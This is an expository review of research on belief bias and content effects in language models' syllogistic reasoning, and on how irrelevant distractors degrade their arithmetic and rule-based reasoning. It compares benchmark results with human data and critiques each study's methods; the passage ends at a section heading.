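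In *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025) ran the fuller comparison on 1,280 syllogisms, again using triples such as labradors, dogs and canines. A conclusion is plausible here if it is true in the world. The table gives percentage accuracy for two of their ten models.

| Model and prompt | Valid, plausible | Valid, implausible | Invalid, plausible | Invalid, implausible |
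|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, direct answer | 100 | 60.9 | 67.5 | 98.0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, chain of thought | 98.7 | 93.1 | 86.6 | 100 |
| Qwen3-14B, direct answer | 97.3 | 60.9 | 90.8 | 97.1 |
| Qwen3-14B, chain of thought | 95.3 | 92.5 | 99.1 | 99.9 |

Implausible conclusions lowered accuracy on valid arguments and raised it on invalid ones, as would happen if models tended to reject such conclusions. This tendency explains most of the pattern for Qwen2.5-32B when it answered directly. With plausible conclusions, it accepted 100% of valid arguments and 32.5% of invalid ones, a difference of 67.5 points. With implausible conclusions, it accepted 60.9% and 2.0%, a difference of 58.9 points. The model accepted implausible conclusions much less often but distinguished valid from invalid arguments nearly as well, which fits the claim that its logic was mostly intact.

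Qwen3-14B fits less well, because the same difference was 88 points for plausible conclusions and 58 for implausible ones. Implausible content therefore also made it worse at judging validity. With a chain of thought, these effects mostly disappeared in both models.

Bertolazzi and colleagues also suggest a different cause, that models represent validity and truth in overlapping ways. They averaged a model's internal activity over arguments it judged valid and subtracted the average for those it judged invalid, then did the same for statements it judged true and false. The two resulting directions had a cosine similarity of roughly 0.5 to 0.6, where 1 would mean identical and 0 unrelated. Adding the "true" direction to the model's activity could change its judgment of validity. If the representations overlap, the model may have no separate judgment of validity for its beliefs to override.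 The researchers suspect that the overlap comes from training text, in which most valid arguments also have true premises.

They then added a correction to Qwen2.5-32B's activations that separated its representations of validity and plausibility. The content effect averages how much more accurate the model is on valid arguments when the conclusion is plausible, and on invalid arguments when it is implausible. This effect fell from 35 points to 7. Accuracy rose only from 81.6% to 82.2%, so the correction removed most of the bias without making the model much better at logic. The overlap between validity and plausibility can't fully explain the content effect, because when models wrote a chain of thought, the overlap was about as large but the effect was far smaller.

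## Syllogisms with believable and unbelievable conclusions

In their 1983 paper *On the Conflict Between Logic and Belief in Syllogistic Reasoning*, the psychologists Jonathan Evans, Julie Barston and Paul Pollard measured belief bias in people. They gave participants syllogisms, arguments in which two premises and a conclusion relate three terms, and asked whether each conclusion followed. They varied the validity of the arguments and the believability of the conclusions separately.

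Across three experiments, people accepted 89% of valid arguments with believable conclusions but only 56% of those with unbelievable ones. They accepted 71% of invalid arguments when the conclusion was believable and 10% when it wasn't. Validity raised acceptance for both kinds of conclusion, but people still accepted invalid arguments with believable conclusions more often than valid arguments with unbelievable ones.

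The usual explanation is that people judge arguments by both fast intuition and slower analysis, and that intuition often decides. In *Assessing the Belief Bias Effect with ROCs* (2010), Dube, Rotello and Heit argued that belief changes how readily people call an argument valid, not how well they reason. Similarly, Flag and Reason seems to have made models more willing to accept arguments but not better at judging them.

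### From people to language models

In their 2022 paper *Language Models Show Human-Like Content Effects on Reasoning Tasks*, Dasgupta, Lampinen and colleagues reported a similar pattern in language models. The models often accepted invalid arguments because the conclusions were believable. Content also affected their answers on the Wason selection task, in which the solver chooses which cards to turn over to test an if-then rule. A 2024 version also tested people and found the same broad pattern in both people and models.

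Those models are long out of date, but some models from 2024 and 2025 still show the effect. The table compares the 1983 results with those of Qwen2.5-7B, one of the smaller models that Bertolazzi and colleagues tested in 2025. It gives the percentage of arguments accepted as valid.

| Who answered | Valid, believable | Valid, unbelievable | Invalid, believable | Invalid, unbelievable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
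| People, 1983 | 89 | 56 | 71 | 10 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, direct answer | 100 | 29 | 19 | 7 |

The content effect, averaged over valid and invalid arguments, was similar for the people (47 points) and Qwen2.5-7B (42 points), but their mistakes differed. Believability changed people's acceptance by 33 points on valid arguments and 61 on invalid ones, and the model's by 71 and 12. People erred mainly by accepting invalid arguments with believable conclusions, while the model erred mainly by rejecting valid arguments with unbelievable ones.

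However, this may not be a real difference between people and models, because they were tested on different arguments. Bertolazzi and colleagues picked the conclusions of their invalid arguments at random from a list of wrong options, which probably made many of them easy to reject, so people might have rejected them too.

### Fourteen models with real and invented terms

*Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* tested 14 models on 160 syllogisms. The researchers adapted 40 from psychology experiments and made three variants of each: one with invented terms such as "blargs" and "zimons", one with the premises swapped, and one with both changes. They did not report how people do on the same items.

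The measure of bias was the difference in accuracy between congruent items, where validity and believability suggest the same answer, and incongruent items, where they conflict. Twelve of the 14 models did better on congruent items, and the average difference was 10.8 points. The difference was below 2 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4.6, which were all at least 99% accurate overall. The largest difference was 46.9 points, for Llama 3.2 3B, a small model that was right 59% of the time.

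The large differences are misleading because the researchers counted every conclusion about blargs and zimons as unbelievable. This put 122 of the 160 items in the unbelievable group, including 80 with invented terms. The published totals imply that 18 valid and 20 invalid items had believable conclusions, while 58 valid and 64 invalid items had unbelievable ones. Most congruent items were therefore invalid and most incongruent items were valid, so a model that rejected every item without reading it would score 78% on congruent items and 26% on incongruent ones, a 52-point difference that would look like belief bias.

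Suppose a model accepts a share v of valid arguments and rejects a share r of invalid ones, whatever they are about. Its expected difference is

(18v + 64r)/82 − (58v + 20r)/78.

The published accuracy figures give v and r for each model. The table compares, in percentage points, the difference such a content-blind model would show with the difference the researchers measured.

| Model | Valid arguments accepted | Measured difference | Expected without any belief bias |
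|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 16% | 47 | 43 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 47% | 32 | 23 |
| Qwen3-Next 80B Thinking | 43% | 28 | 30 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 87% | 13 | 2 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 93% | −14 | −25 |

Nearly all of the largest difference, 47 points, comes from a tendency to answer "incorrect". Gemma 3 27B probably did favour believable conclusions, despite its apparent reverse bias, because it accepted so many arguments that its difference should have been even more negative. Over all 14 models, the expected difference averages about 7 points, which leaves roughly 4 of the original 10.8. These rough estimates don't change the result for the strongest models, because a model that is almost always right has little room for either kind of bias.

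A simpler measure in the same study is how often a model gave the same verdict on a syllogism whether its terms were real or invented. Gemini 2.5 Flash did so 99% of the time and Llama 3.1 8B 76%. Llama 3.2 3B reached 92%, but it rejected nearly every syllogism, so most of its verdicts would match anyway.

### Valid arguments only: BIS Reasoning 1.0

Nguyen, Tachibana and colleagues (2025), in *BIS Reasoning 1.0*, wrote 5,000 Japanese syllogisms that are all valid and all have conclusions contrary to common belief. The right answer is always "yes". Their accuracy figures, in percent, include these:

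| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, medium reasoning effort | 99.7 |
| Qwen3-32B, without thinking | 99.6 |
| Qwen3-32B, with thinking | 99.1 |
| GPT-5-nano, medium reasoning effort | 98.8 |
| llm-jp-3.1-13b-instruct4 | 84.7 |
| GPT-4o | 79.5 |
| GPT-5-nano, minimum reasoning effort | 69.2 |
| llm-jp-3-13b-instruct3 | 11.1 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 7.2 |

Claude 3 Opus, a model from early 2024, scored 7%, which is far below guessing and means it answered "no" to almost everything. The low scores are therefore evidence of a strong tendency to reject, either because the conclusions sounded false or for some other reason. The high scores are harder to interpret because, as with Hierarchical Syllogisms, a model that always answered "yes" would get 100%. Bertolazzi and colleagues provide a partial check for Qwen3-32B. When it answered English syllogisms directly, it rejected 86% of invalid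 arguments with plausible conclusions and 92% of those with implausible ones, so it doesn't accept everything.

Raising the reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model works through before answering, improved GPT-5-nano's score by almost 30 points. Both rows show the same model, so differences in size or training data can't explain the gain. But thinking did not improve Qwen3-32B's score.

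The prompt also affected the results. Nguyen and colleagues retested GPT-4o on 100 problems it had got wrong. It got 5 right when the original prompt was repeated and 3 with a casual version. It got 65 right with a polite version, which is hard to explain logically. It got 76 right when warned that the argument might conflict with belief and told to attend strictly to logic, and 87 when asked to reason step by step. As with the 14 models, there are no human scores for these items. The better prompts may also have only made GPT-4o say "yes" more often.

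### The SemEval-2026 competition

SemEval-2026 Task 11 had four subtasks, two in English and two covering 12 languages. The task included invalid arguments and, in two subtasks, irrelevant premises. In one item from the training set, the premises are that not all canines are fish and that no fish are mammals, and the conclusion is that every canine is a mammal. The conclusion is true, but it doesn't follow from the premises.

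Several teams had perfect scores, but most of their systems didn't use a language model for the logic. Fu, He and colleagues (2026) used a language model and pattern matching to extract each argument's form, then looked it up in a table of the 24 valid forms. Muhamad, Lopo and colleagues (2026), in *ITLC at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, used Gemini 3 Flash to rewrite each argument in a standard form such as "All B are A", with letters in place of the terms, then checked the result with a program. Shaikh, Naqi and colleagues (2026), in *HABIB_TAZ at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, instead trained mDeBERTaV3, a multilingual text-classification network, on syllogisms generated by rule. They scored 100% on the English subtask with irrelevant premises, both for judging validity and for identifying the relevant premises.

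The same papers also tested models that answered directly, and those results say more about belief bias. The competition's content effect averages the absolute differences in accuracy between the groups of arguments. Absolute differences can't cancel out, so random errors alone produce a positive figure. For an unbiased system with accuracy a and N arguments in each of the four groups, *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* derives an expected content effect of about

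200 √[a(1 − a) / (πN)].

The competition's English test had 191 arguments, about 48 per group. The table shows the formula's results for Gemini 3 Flash and the much smaller Qwen3-4B. Every Gemini 3 Flash test had about 48 arguments per group, and the UFAL-CUNI team tested Qwen3-4B on 500 arguments.

| Model and test | Accuracy (%) | Content effect | Expected from chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, English | 98.4 | 2.1 | 2.0 |
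| Gemini 3 Flash, English, irrelevant premises | 95.8 | 5.0 | 3.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, 12 languages | 96.9 | 4.2 | 2.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, 12 languages, irrelevant premises | 87.0 | 7.3 | 5.5 |
| Qwen3-4B, English | 84.2 | 14.7 | 3.7 |
| Qwen3-4B, English, irrelevant premises | 83.4 | 14.9 | 3.8 |

Gemini 3 Flash shows no clear belief bias in any of the four tests. Irrelevant premises lowered its accuracy by about 3 points in English and 10 in the multilingual test, where, according to Muhamad and colleagues, it often picked related distractors instead of the necessary premises.

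Qwen3-4B was clearly biased by how believable the conclusions were, but adding three to five irrelevant premises on the same topic hardly changed its accuracy or its bias, much as in the experiment by Hoppe and colleagues. Qwen3-4B scored 64 out of 100 at identifying which premises mattered, while the full system with a theorem prover scored 88.

Translating the arguments into logic didn't remove the bias when Qwen3-4B judged the formulas itself. Its content effect was 20 points, higher than with ordinary sentences. A likely reason is that the formulas kept names such as "dog" and "animal", which still indicated what the arguments were about. When a theorem prover judged the formulas, the content effect fell to 2.3 points.

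Only four of the entries in the English validity subtask had a content effect significantly different from an unbiased system's. Some of the remaining errors are also open to dispute. Muhamad and colleagues cite Gemini's acceptance of this argument as a case of plausibility bias: no bikes are cars, all bikes are vehicles, so some vehicles are bikes. In Aristotle's logic, which the competition adopted, "all bikes are vehicles" implies that there are bikes, so the conclusion follows. The competition's label is "invalid", apparently because the argument doesn't have the structure of a proper syllogism. Gemini's answer may therefore be correct, whether or not plausibility influenced it.

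### Directions for validity and plausibility

The accuracy scores show that plausibility affects judgments of validity, but not how. Bertolazzi and colleagues looked for the cause in the models' activations, the lists of numbers a model computes at each layer as it processes text. Each list defines a point in a space with thousands of dimensions.

The researchers gave ten models two tasks. In one, a model judged whether a syllogism was valid, and in the other, whether a single statement, such as "All evergreens are pines", was true. They recorded the activations just before the model answered. They grouped the items by the model's answers, right or wrong, because they were studying what the model judged to be valid or true. At each layer, they then computed a direction for validity and one for plausibility by subtracting the average activation for one answer from the average for the other.

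To test whether a direction affected the answers, the researchers added it to the activations when the model was about to answer "invalid" and subtracted it when the model was about to answer "valid". This changed almost nothing in the early layers but reversed nearly every answer in some late layers. They compared the two directions only in layers where each reversed more than three quarters of the answers.

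In the two models they studied most closely, the cosine similarity between the directions was between 0.48 and 0.64, which is an angle of about 50 to 61 degrees. Unrelated directions would be at 90 degrees. As controls, they computed directions for whether a request was harmless and for whether one of the syllogisms' categories included another. Both were nearly unrelated to the validity direction, with similarities between −0.17 and 0.13. The overlap therefore doesn't come only from using two-way questions or similar words.

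They then used each direction in the other task. Adding or subtracting the plausibility direction reversed most judgments of validity in at least one late layer of nearly every model, and the validity direction did the same to judgments of truth. The exception was Qwen3-4B, where it reversed about half. This is stronger evidence than the overlap alone, because the text of the problem stayed the same and only the activations changed.

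The two directions may share a general tendency to approve, in addition to or instead of a confusion between validity and truth, and the controls don't rule this out. "Valid" and "true" are both words of approval, and the researchers took the activations just before the model wrote one of these words or its opposite. "Harmless" is also a favourable answer, which counts against this reading, but it is a judgment about a request, not about whether something is correct.

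The overlap modestly predicts the size of the bias. Bertolazzi and colleagues fitted a regression to 57 combinations of model and prompt, allowing for differences between models. Each 0.1 increase in similarity was associated with a 5.6-point increase in the content effect (95% interval, 1 to 10 points). The style of prompt mattered more than the overlap. Answering directly instead of using a chain of thought was associated with a 19-point increase, while going from a similarity of 0.48 to 0.64 would add only about 9 points.

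### Changing the activations to reduce the bias

The correction that reduced Qwen2.5-32B's content effect from 35 points to 7 used a different vector. Bertolazzi and colleagues took the average activation during the validity task, subtracted the average during the truth task, multiplied the difference by 1.5 and added it at a single layer. The two tasks had different instructions, so adding this vector may partly have the same effect as an instruction to judge the argument and not the conclusion, like the prompt that told GPT-4o to attend strictly to logic.

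For Qwen3-14B, they report that the content effect fell from 21 points to 4 and accuracy rose from 86.5% to 96.7%. The 96.7% figure needs checking, because the paper's main table gives the same number for that model with a chain of thought, and its appendix gives a different one. They also chose the layer by comparing results across layers, which tends to inflate the final score.

Valentino, Kim and colleagues had earlier tried this technique, known generally as activation steering, in *Mitigating Content Effects on Reasoning in Language Models through Fine-grained Activation Steering* (2025). They built their vectors by contrasting activations that led to correct answers with those that led to content-biased ones. This pushes a model towards correct answers without relying on a theory of why it makes mistakes. Bertolazzi and colleagues started from such a theory, so their success is also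 some evidence for it.

Such experiments can reveal differences between models that accuracy scores miss. The overlap between validity and plausibility persists when a model writes a chain of thought, so a content effect close to zero doesn't show that the model has separated the two. The written steps may only keep the overlap from having much effect on the model's answers. That could matter if someone later uses the same model without a chain of thought.

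### Revising a conclusion that the model has already drawn

A model can also fail to revise an answer it has just inferred when given evidence against it. *DERELAB* (Sadhu, Shahad and Marino, 2026) tested this kind of "belief" with conversations about invented things, so that world knowledge could not affect the results.

The reasoning is non-monotonic, meaning that a new fact can overturn an earlier conclusion, as when Tweety the bird turns out to be a penguin. A model might read that kitylus normally glow and that Atool is a kitylu, and conclude that Atool glows. Later messages add facts one at a time. Some support the conclusion, some defeat it (such as that Atool is an exception), and some are irrelevant. After each message, the model must again answer whether Atool glows.

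Sadhu and colleagues define the bias gap as a model's accuracy after supporting messages minus its accuracy after defeating messages, counting only cases where the model had just answered "yes". The table gives the gap in percentage points for chains of default rules and for inheritance, in which members of a category take on its properties.

| Model | Default rules | Inheritance |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 94 | 25 |
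| GPT-5-mini | 67 | 0 |
| Qwen3-32B, without thinking | 67 | 30 |
| Qwen3-32B, with thinking | 1 | 7 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 9 | 25 |

Thinking mode nearly eliminated the gap for Qwen3-32B on default rules. But GPT-5-mini, also a reasoning model, had as large a gap on these rules as Qwen3-32B did without thinking. GPT-5.1 gave the right answer after only 3.5% of the messages that should have changed its answer.

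The researchers call this confirmation bias, which assumes that the models keep their answers because they have already given them. But a model that said "yes" every time, regardless of its earlier answers, would have a gap of 100 points. When a second question asked what effect a defeating message had, GPT-5-mini correctly said "weakening" 95% of the time, yet it answered the main question correctly only 20% of the time. Sadhu and colleagues take this as a failure to act on something the model had understood. Another possible explanation is that the model read the rules more loosely, since in ordinary English evidence can weaken a conclusion without overturning it.

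The order of the two questions also affected the gap. When the question about the message's effect came first, Qwen3-32B's gap without thinking rose from 67 to 82 points. For a Gemma 4 model that had seemed unbiased on default rules, the gap rose from −1 to 26 points. There are no human results for these conversations, so it isn't known whether people would revise their answers more often.

DERELAB also tests the opposite mistake, changing an answer when nothing relevant has changed. In conversations about branching categories, some messages concern a different branch from the one in question. Llama 3.1 8B wrongly changed its answer after 36% of these messages, while GPT-5.1 and Gemma-4-31B did so after fewer than 1%. On inheritance problems, GPT-5.1 kept its first answer in only about 5% of the conversations where the right answer changed, compared with 43% on default rules. Its low rate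 of wrong changes therefore isn't simply due to a tendency to keep its first answer.

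## GSM-DC: irrelevant facts added in measured amounts

Arithmetic word problems are convenient for measuring how much harm each extra distractor does, because an irrelevant quantity can't contradict anything in the problem and a program can control exactly how many there are. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark called GSM-DC for this purpose in *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*. It extends a 2023 experiment in which every problem had one distractor.

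### One irrelevant sentence

In *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023) added one irrelevant sentence to each of 100 problems from GSM8K, a collection of school arithmetic problems. In one problem, Jessica is six years older than Claire, who will be 20 in two years, and the question is how old Jessica is now. The added sentence compares Jessica's age with that of Claire's father twenty years ago, which doesn't change the answer of 24.

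GSM-IC contains 58,052 problems, made by varying the irrelevant sentence added to the original problems. The tests used a sample of 4,000. With a chain of thought, OpenAI's code-davinci-002 solved 95% of the original problems but only 72% of the altered ones. Telling the model that it could ignore irrelevant information raised this to 78%, and taking a majority vote over 20 solutions raised it to 88%.

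Accuracy was 81% when the irrelevant sentence was about a different topic, such as a shoe size, and 63% when it was on the problem's own topic. Accuracy was also about 8 points lower when the sentence mentioned a relative or neighbour of someone in the problem than when it mentioned a stranger.

Some of the drop from 95% may come from how Shi and colleagues picked the problems. They kept only those that at least one of their prompting methods had already solved, and a model that solved a problem by luck might fail it after any change of wording. But this would affect both kinds of sentence, so it doesn't explain the 18-point difference between them.

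They also report that the model solved every tested version of only 6% of the 100 problems. This low figure partly reflects the number of versions, about 40 per problem. Even a model that was right 95% of the time, independently on each version, would get all 40 right for only about 13% of the problems (0.95⁴⁰).

*Adaptive Distraction* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports that fixed sentences of this kind have little effect on newer models. *GSM-Noise* found that noise in school problems could still hurt the performance of open models, while closed models were more robust. Small models remain easy to distract when the added text is closely tied to the problem. *DAGGER* (Al Nazi, Roy Dipta and Kar, 2026) tested this in Bangla and found that ordinary models with 3 to 12 billion parameters lost up to 41 points. Two small reasoning models lost 14 to 20 points, although they wrote about five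 times as much.

### A problem as a graph

GSM-DC represents each problem as a graph in which every node is a quantity and every arrow leads from a quantity to one computed from it. The generator first builds a graph without loops and chooses a path of quantities that leads to the answer. It then attaches distractors using only arrows that lead away from this path, so no quantity in the solution depends on a distractor and the answer can't change. Finally, it turns the graph into sentences and shuffles them.

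The following problem is simplified from one in the paper. To keep the numbers small, all arithmetic is modulo 5, meaning only the remainder after dividing by 5 counts.

- The Arts Campus has 3 supermarkets (a = 3).
- The Science Park has one more grocer than the Arts Campus has supermarkets (b = a + 1 = 4).
- The Arts Campus has four times as many butchers as the Science Park has grocers (c = 4b = 16, which becomes 1).

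The question is how many butchers the Arts Campus has, and the graph is simply a → b → c. Two distractors can now be added:

- The number of fishmongers on the Arts Campus is the sum of its supermarkets, its butchers and the Science Park's grocers (d = a + b + c = 8, which becomes 3).
- The Engineering Campus has 4 supermarkets (e = 4).

The graph gains a separate node e and arrows from a, b and c to d. The path a → b → c is unchanged, and the answer is still 1.

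A program checks each solution in three ways. Answer accuracy requires only the right final number. Path accuracy requires the solution to use every quantity it needs, with the right dependencies, and no others. Step accuracy also requires all the arithmetic to be right. Here is how four possible solutions would score:

| Written solution | Path | Steps | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = 3, b = a + 1 = 4, c = 4b = 1 | right | right | right |
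| a = 3, b = a + 1 = 4, c = 4b = 2 | right | wrong | wrong |
| e = 4, c = 4e = 1 | wrong | wrong | right |
| e = 4, a = 3, b = a + 1 = 4, c = 4b = 1 | wrong | wrong | right |

The solution in the third row confuses the Engineering Campus's supermarkets with the Science Park's grocers and gets the right answer only because there are four of each. The solution in the last row contains an unnecessary line but no mistake, and Saparov and He would have accepted a proof with such a line. But in GSM-DC, a model that worked out every quantity in the text before answering would fail on path and steps whenever the problem contained a distractor.

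### More distractors and longer solutions

Yang and colleagues tested six models, none of them reasoning models, on problems with 2 to 5 steps and 1 to 15 distractors. They used 100 problems for each combination. The prompt contained five worked examples and a list of which quantities could depend on which.

Step accuracy fell for all the models as the number of distractors rose. On five-step problems, it fell from 43% with one distractor to 19% with 15 for Grok 3 Beta, and from 26% to 2% for GPT-4.1. GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.3 70B also declined from much higher scores on the easiest problems. Llama 3.1 8B stayed below 20% and Llama 3.2 1B below 10% throughout, so their accuracy had little room to fall.

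Yang and colleagues describe the growth in errors with a power law. If E is the error rate, m the number of distractors and r the number of steps,

E ∝ m^δ(r).

For Grok 3 Beta, the GSM-DC paper estimates the exponent δ at about 0.11 on two-step problems and 0.49 on five-step problems. Doubling the number of distractors would then multiply the error rate by 1.08 on two-step problems and by 1.40 on five-step problems.

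The larger exponent doesn't fit the step accuracies. Grok's error rate on five-step problems rose from 57% to 81%, which implies an exponent of

ln(81/57) / ln 15 = 0.13.

With an exponent of 0.49, the error rate would have grown almost fourfold, to more than 200%. The published exponent may describe final answers, where the error rate started lower, but the paper doesn't specify this. The same calculation for GPT-4.1 gives 0.10. Errors clearly increase with the number of distractors, but the exact form of the law is doubtful.

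Distractors hurt performance more on longer problems, as they did for GPT-4 on false ontologies. Some of this is expected, because a longer solution has more places where a model can mistakenly use an irrelevant quantity.

### Wrong paths and wrong sums

The models' final answers held up much better than their written steps. Grok 3 Beta gave the right answer more than half the time in every condition, even where its step accuracy was 19%. Luck explains part of the difference, since there are only five possible answers. If every faulty solution had a one-in-five chance of ending on the right number, Grok would have been right

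0.19 + 0.81/5 = 35%

of the time. The remaining right answers probably came from solutions that were mostly sound but included something unnecessary or left something out. The drop in step accuracy therefore overstates how often distractors led to a wrong answer, although it does show that models often fail to keep irrelevant quantities out of their work.

The training experiments, in which Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B, separate path errors from arithmetic errors most clearly. After training on problems without distractors, the model chose the right path on 41.3% of problems with distractors and got all the steps right on 35.9%. This means 58.7% of its solutions had a wrong path and 5.4% had a right path with wrong arithmetic. Training with distractors reduced wrong paths to 25.3% and right paths with wrong arithmetic to 1.5%.

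Yang and colleagues conclude that distractors disrupt arithmetic as well as the choice of path. The model trained without distractors made more arithmetic errors when it chose the right path, but they don't report how many it made on problems without distractors, which is the comparison needed to test this conclusion. Arithmetic modulo 5 is also easy to get wrong without distractors. In one example, GPT-4o-mini chose the right quantities but computed 3 − 4 as 0, when the answer modulo 5 is 4.

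### Training with distractors

For the main comparison, Yang and colleagues trained the model on 30,000 problems with up to 15 steps, varying only the number of distractors in the problems. They then tested it on problems of lengths covered in training and on longer ones of 16 to 22 steps. The table gives step accuracy in percent.

| Distractors in training | Familiar lengths, with distractors | Familiar lengths, without | Unfamiliar lengths, with distractors | Unfamiliar lengths, without |
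|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36 | 82 | 13 | 17 |
| Light | 65 | 67 | 7 | 7 |
| Medium | 66 | 69 | 7 | 10 |
| Hard | 78 | 82 | 19 | 20 |
| Mixed | 73 | 78 | 15 | 16 |

Training with many distractors nearly removed their effect on problems of lengths seen in training. When distractors were added, the model trained without them lost 46 points, while the model trained with many lost 4. Both models did equally well on problems without distractors.

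The models trained with light and medium levels of distractors did worse than the one trained without distractors on clean problems. They also did worse on problems of unfamiliar length, with or without distractors. This shouldn't have happened if training on a few distractors simply taught a model to ignore noise. Yang and colleagues report no repeated training runs, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

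The number of distractors in a "light" or "hard" problem also depends on the length of the solution. The graphs have a maximum size, so longer solutions leave less room for distractors. A hard problem with a two-step solution has at least five distractors, but one with a 16-step solution may have only two. Light problems have none once the solution reaches 11 steps. The tests on unfamiliar lengths therefore mostly measure the effect of length.

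Training with distractors didn't help much on longer problems. On problems with 16 steps, the model trained with mixed amounts of distractors scored 33%, compared with 22% for the model trained without them. At 17 steps both scored 21%, and at 22 steps both scored 6%.

### Scoring each step

Yang and colleagues also changed how the trained models searched for a solution. The model proposed several first steps, and a separate process reward model scored each one. The program kept the best-scoring ones, had the model extend them by a step, and repeated this until the solutions were complete. This search is meant to keep the model from committing to useless steps, as text-davinci-002 did on PrOntoQA.

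The search raised the hard-trained model's step accuracy on unfamiliar lengths from 18.6% to 24.2%. The medium-trained model gained the most, rising from 7.2% to 13.5%. On familiar lengths, the gains were between 0.5 and 4.3 points. Yang and colleagues didn't compare the search with a majority vote over the same number of solutions, so some of the gain may come from making more attempts.

The reward model may also have learned from faulty labels. To label its training data, a program looked for the first error in each solution and marked that step and every later one as wrong. In one published example, the first mistake is subtracting the wrong number when computing the fourth quantity, but the labels mark everything from the second quantity on as wrong. If this happened often, a reward model trained on better labels might have helped more.

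Al Nazi and colleagues had the model mark what was irrelevant. It wrote out a graph of the quantities and labelled each as a distractor or not, and a program then did the calculation. On their two sets of Bangla problems, distractors lowered Gemma 3 12B's accuracy by about 23 points when it used a chain of thought, by 13 points when it was only asked for a graph, and by 12 to 14 points after it was trained on the graph format. So the format seems to have made the model less distractible, while the training seems to have mainly improved its overall accuracy. The trained model also used 89% fewer tokens than the reasoning models.

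### Training on rules and invented facts

Two earlier training studies used problems closer to PrOntoQA's. Chen, Weiss and colleagues (2023), in *RECKONING*, used ProofWriter, a set of problems with facts such as "the cow is big" and rules such as "if something is big then it chases the dog". They reasoned that a language model isn't distracted by the many irrelevant facts stored in its weights, so it might handle a problem's facts better if they were stored in the weights too.

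RECKONING makes a temporary copy of the model for each problem and trains it briefly on the problem's statements. With θ for the weights, K for the statements, L for the model's error in predicting their text and α for the step size, each update is

θₙ₊₁ = θₙ − α∇L(θₙ, K).

The updated copy then answers the question without seeing the statements again. An outer round of training adjusts the starting weights so that a few such updates are enough.

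Chen and colleagues used GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters. With all of ProofWriter's distractors included, about seven per question, RECKONING scored 82.5%, while the same model fine-tuned to read the statements in its prompt scored 70.9%. Both had scored over 99% without distractors. A model that never saw the statements scored about 64%, presumably because one answer is more common. Reading the statements in the prompt therefore added only about 7 points. On the longest problems, the larger GPT-2 XL scored 70% with RECKONING and 65% with the statements in its prompt.

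Chen and colleagues had also trained both versions to write out the relevant statements. When they removed this from RECKONING's training, its accuracy with distractors fell by about 18 points, roughly to the level of a model that had seen no relevant facts. Storing facts in the weights therefore wasn't enough, and RECKONING also seems to have needed to learn which statements mattered.

Morishita, Morio and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs via Principled Synthetic Logic Corpus*, trained much larger models on 100,000 generated proofs about invented facts. Each problem had up to 20 distractors, many of them similar to statements the proof needed. For example, if a proof needs the rule "if a Foo star exists, a Bar star exists", a distractor might be "if a Foo star and a Baz star exist, a Bar star exists", with nothing to establish that a Baz star exists. An earlier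 version of the corpus, described in *Learning Deductive Reasoning from Synthetic Corpus based on Formal Logic* (2023), also took distractors from the premises of a separate proof. A model that starts from those premises can reason validly but reaches an irrelevant conclusion.

Training on the 2024 corpus raised Llama 3.1 70B's average on a group of logic benchmarks from 57.4% to 66.1%. The 8-billion-parameter version rose from 42.8% to 52.2%, but only to 49.9% when Morishita and colleagues left out the distractors, so distractors account for about 2 of the 9 points gained. Building the invented facts from 100 words instead of about 100,000 made no difference on these benchmarks. This doesn't show that invented content is unimportant, because even 100 words can produce many arbitrary statements.

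When the training method did not keep the weights close to their original values, models trained on invented facts did worse than models without this training, probably because the invented facts displaced real knowledge.

### From quantities to rules

A distractor like the number of fishmongers can be computed from known quantities but isn't needed. Similarly, in an ontology, "every sheep is a mammal" allows a valid but useless step about Alex the sheep. The other distractor, the Engineering Campus's supermarkets, is more like a rule about dogs when Alex isn't a dog.

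The search is different, however. Each quantity in GSM-DC has one definition, so a system can start from the question and look up whatever each quantity depends on. In an ontology, working backwards can mean trying several rules before finding one that applies. Fifteen extra rules could therefore be much harder to handle than fifteen extra quantities, or easier if none of them connects to the question. The growth rates from GSM-DC can't be applied to ontologies, and arithmetic errors have no direct equivalent in chains of hops.

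The effect of relatedness seems to carry over. Irrelevant sentences from Wikipedia hardly affected the models that Hoppe and colleagues tested on original premises, while GPT-4 lost up to 28 points when given rules that mostly applied to the individual in question. *RuleArena* (2024) controlled for length. In its tax problems, adding irrelevant rules lowered accuracy significantly, but adding the same amount of meaningless filler lowered it only slightly. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) also found that accuracy fell as distractors became more similar to the question.

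Training on distractors also helps with rules, as Morishita and colleagues show, but it doesn't make a model immune. In *BoardgameQA* (2023), fine-tuned models coped with a few distracting facts and rules but did substantially worse with more.

These experiments show that distractors alone can cause losses as large as GPT-4's. None of them uses premises that contradict common knowledge, so they don't test whether false premises make a model more distractible.

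*The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (Islam, Ameen and Hamid, November 2026) tested sixteen models on a four-step chain with random names and up to 128 irrelevant rules. Only some models lost accuracy, mainly at the highest counts. This suggests that newer open models can ignore very large numbers of irrelevant rules, but the rules were designed to share no terms with the chain, so a model could reach the answer by following matching words from the starting fact. The right answer was also "true" in all of these problems, so a model that always said "true" would have scored 100%. In another part of the test, Islam and colleagues added a contradiction and counted only "indeterminate" as correct. The models without reasoning training scored close to zero, mostly because they followed the chain and ignored the contradiction.

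## Reasoning models given irrelevant documents, chat history and tool output

The reasoning models of June 2025 made few mistakes on false ontologies with distractors, but those problems were short. In everyday use, a model may have to answer a question after reading search results, earlier conversations and tool output, much of it irrelevant. Studies from 2026 found that such material still causes errors, but their results conflict on whether it lengthens or shortens models' reasoning.

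### Three kinds of added text

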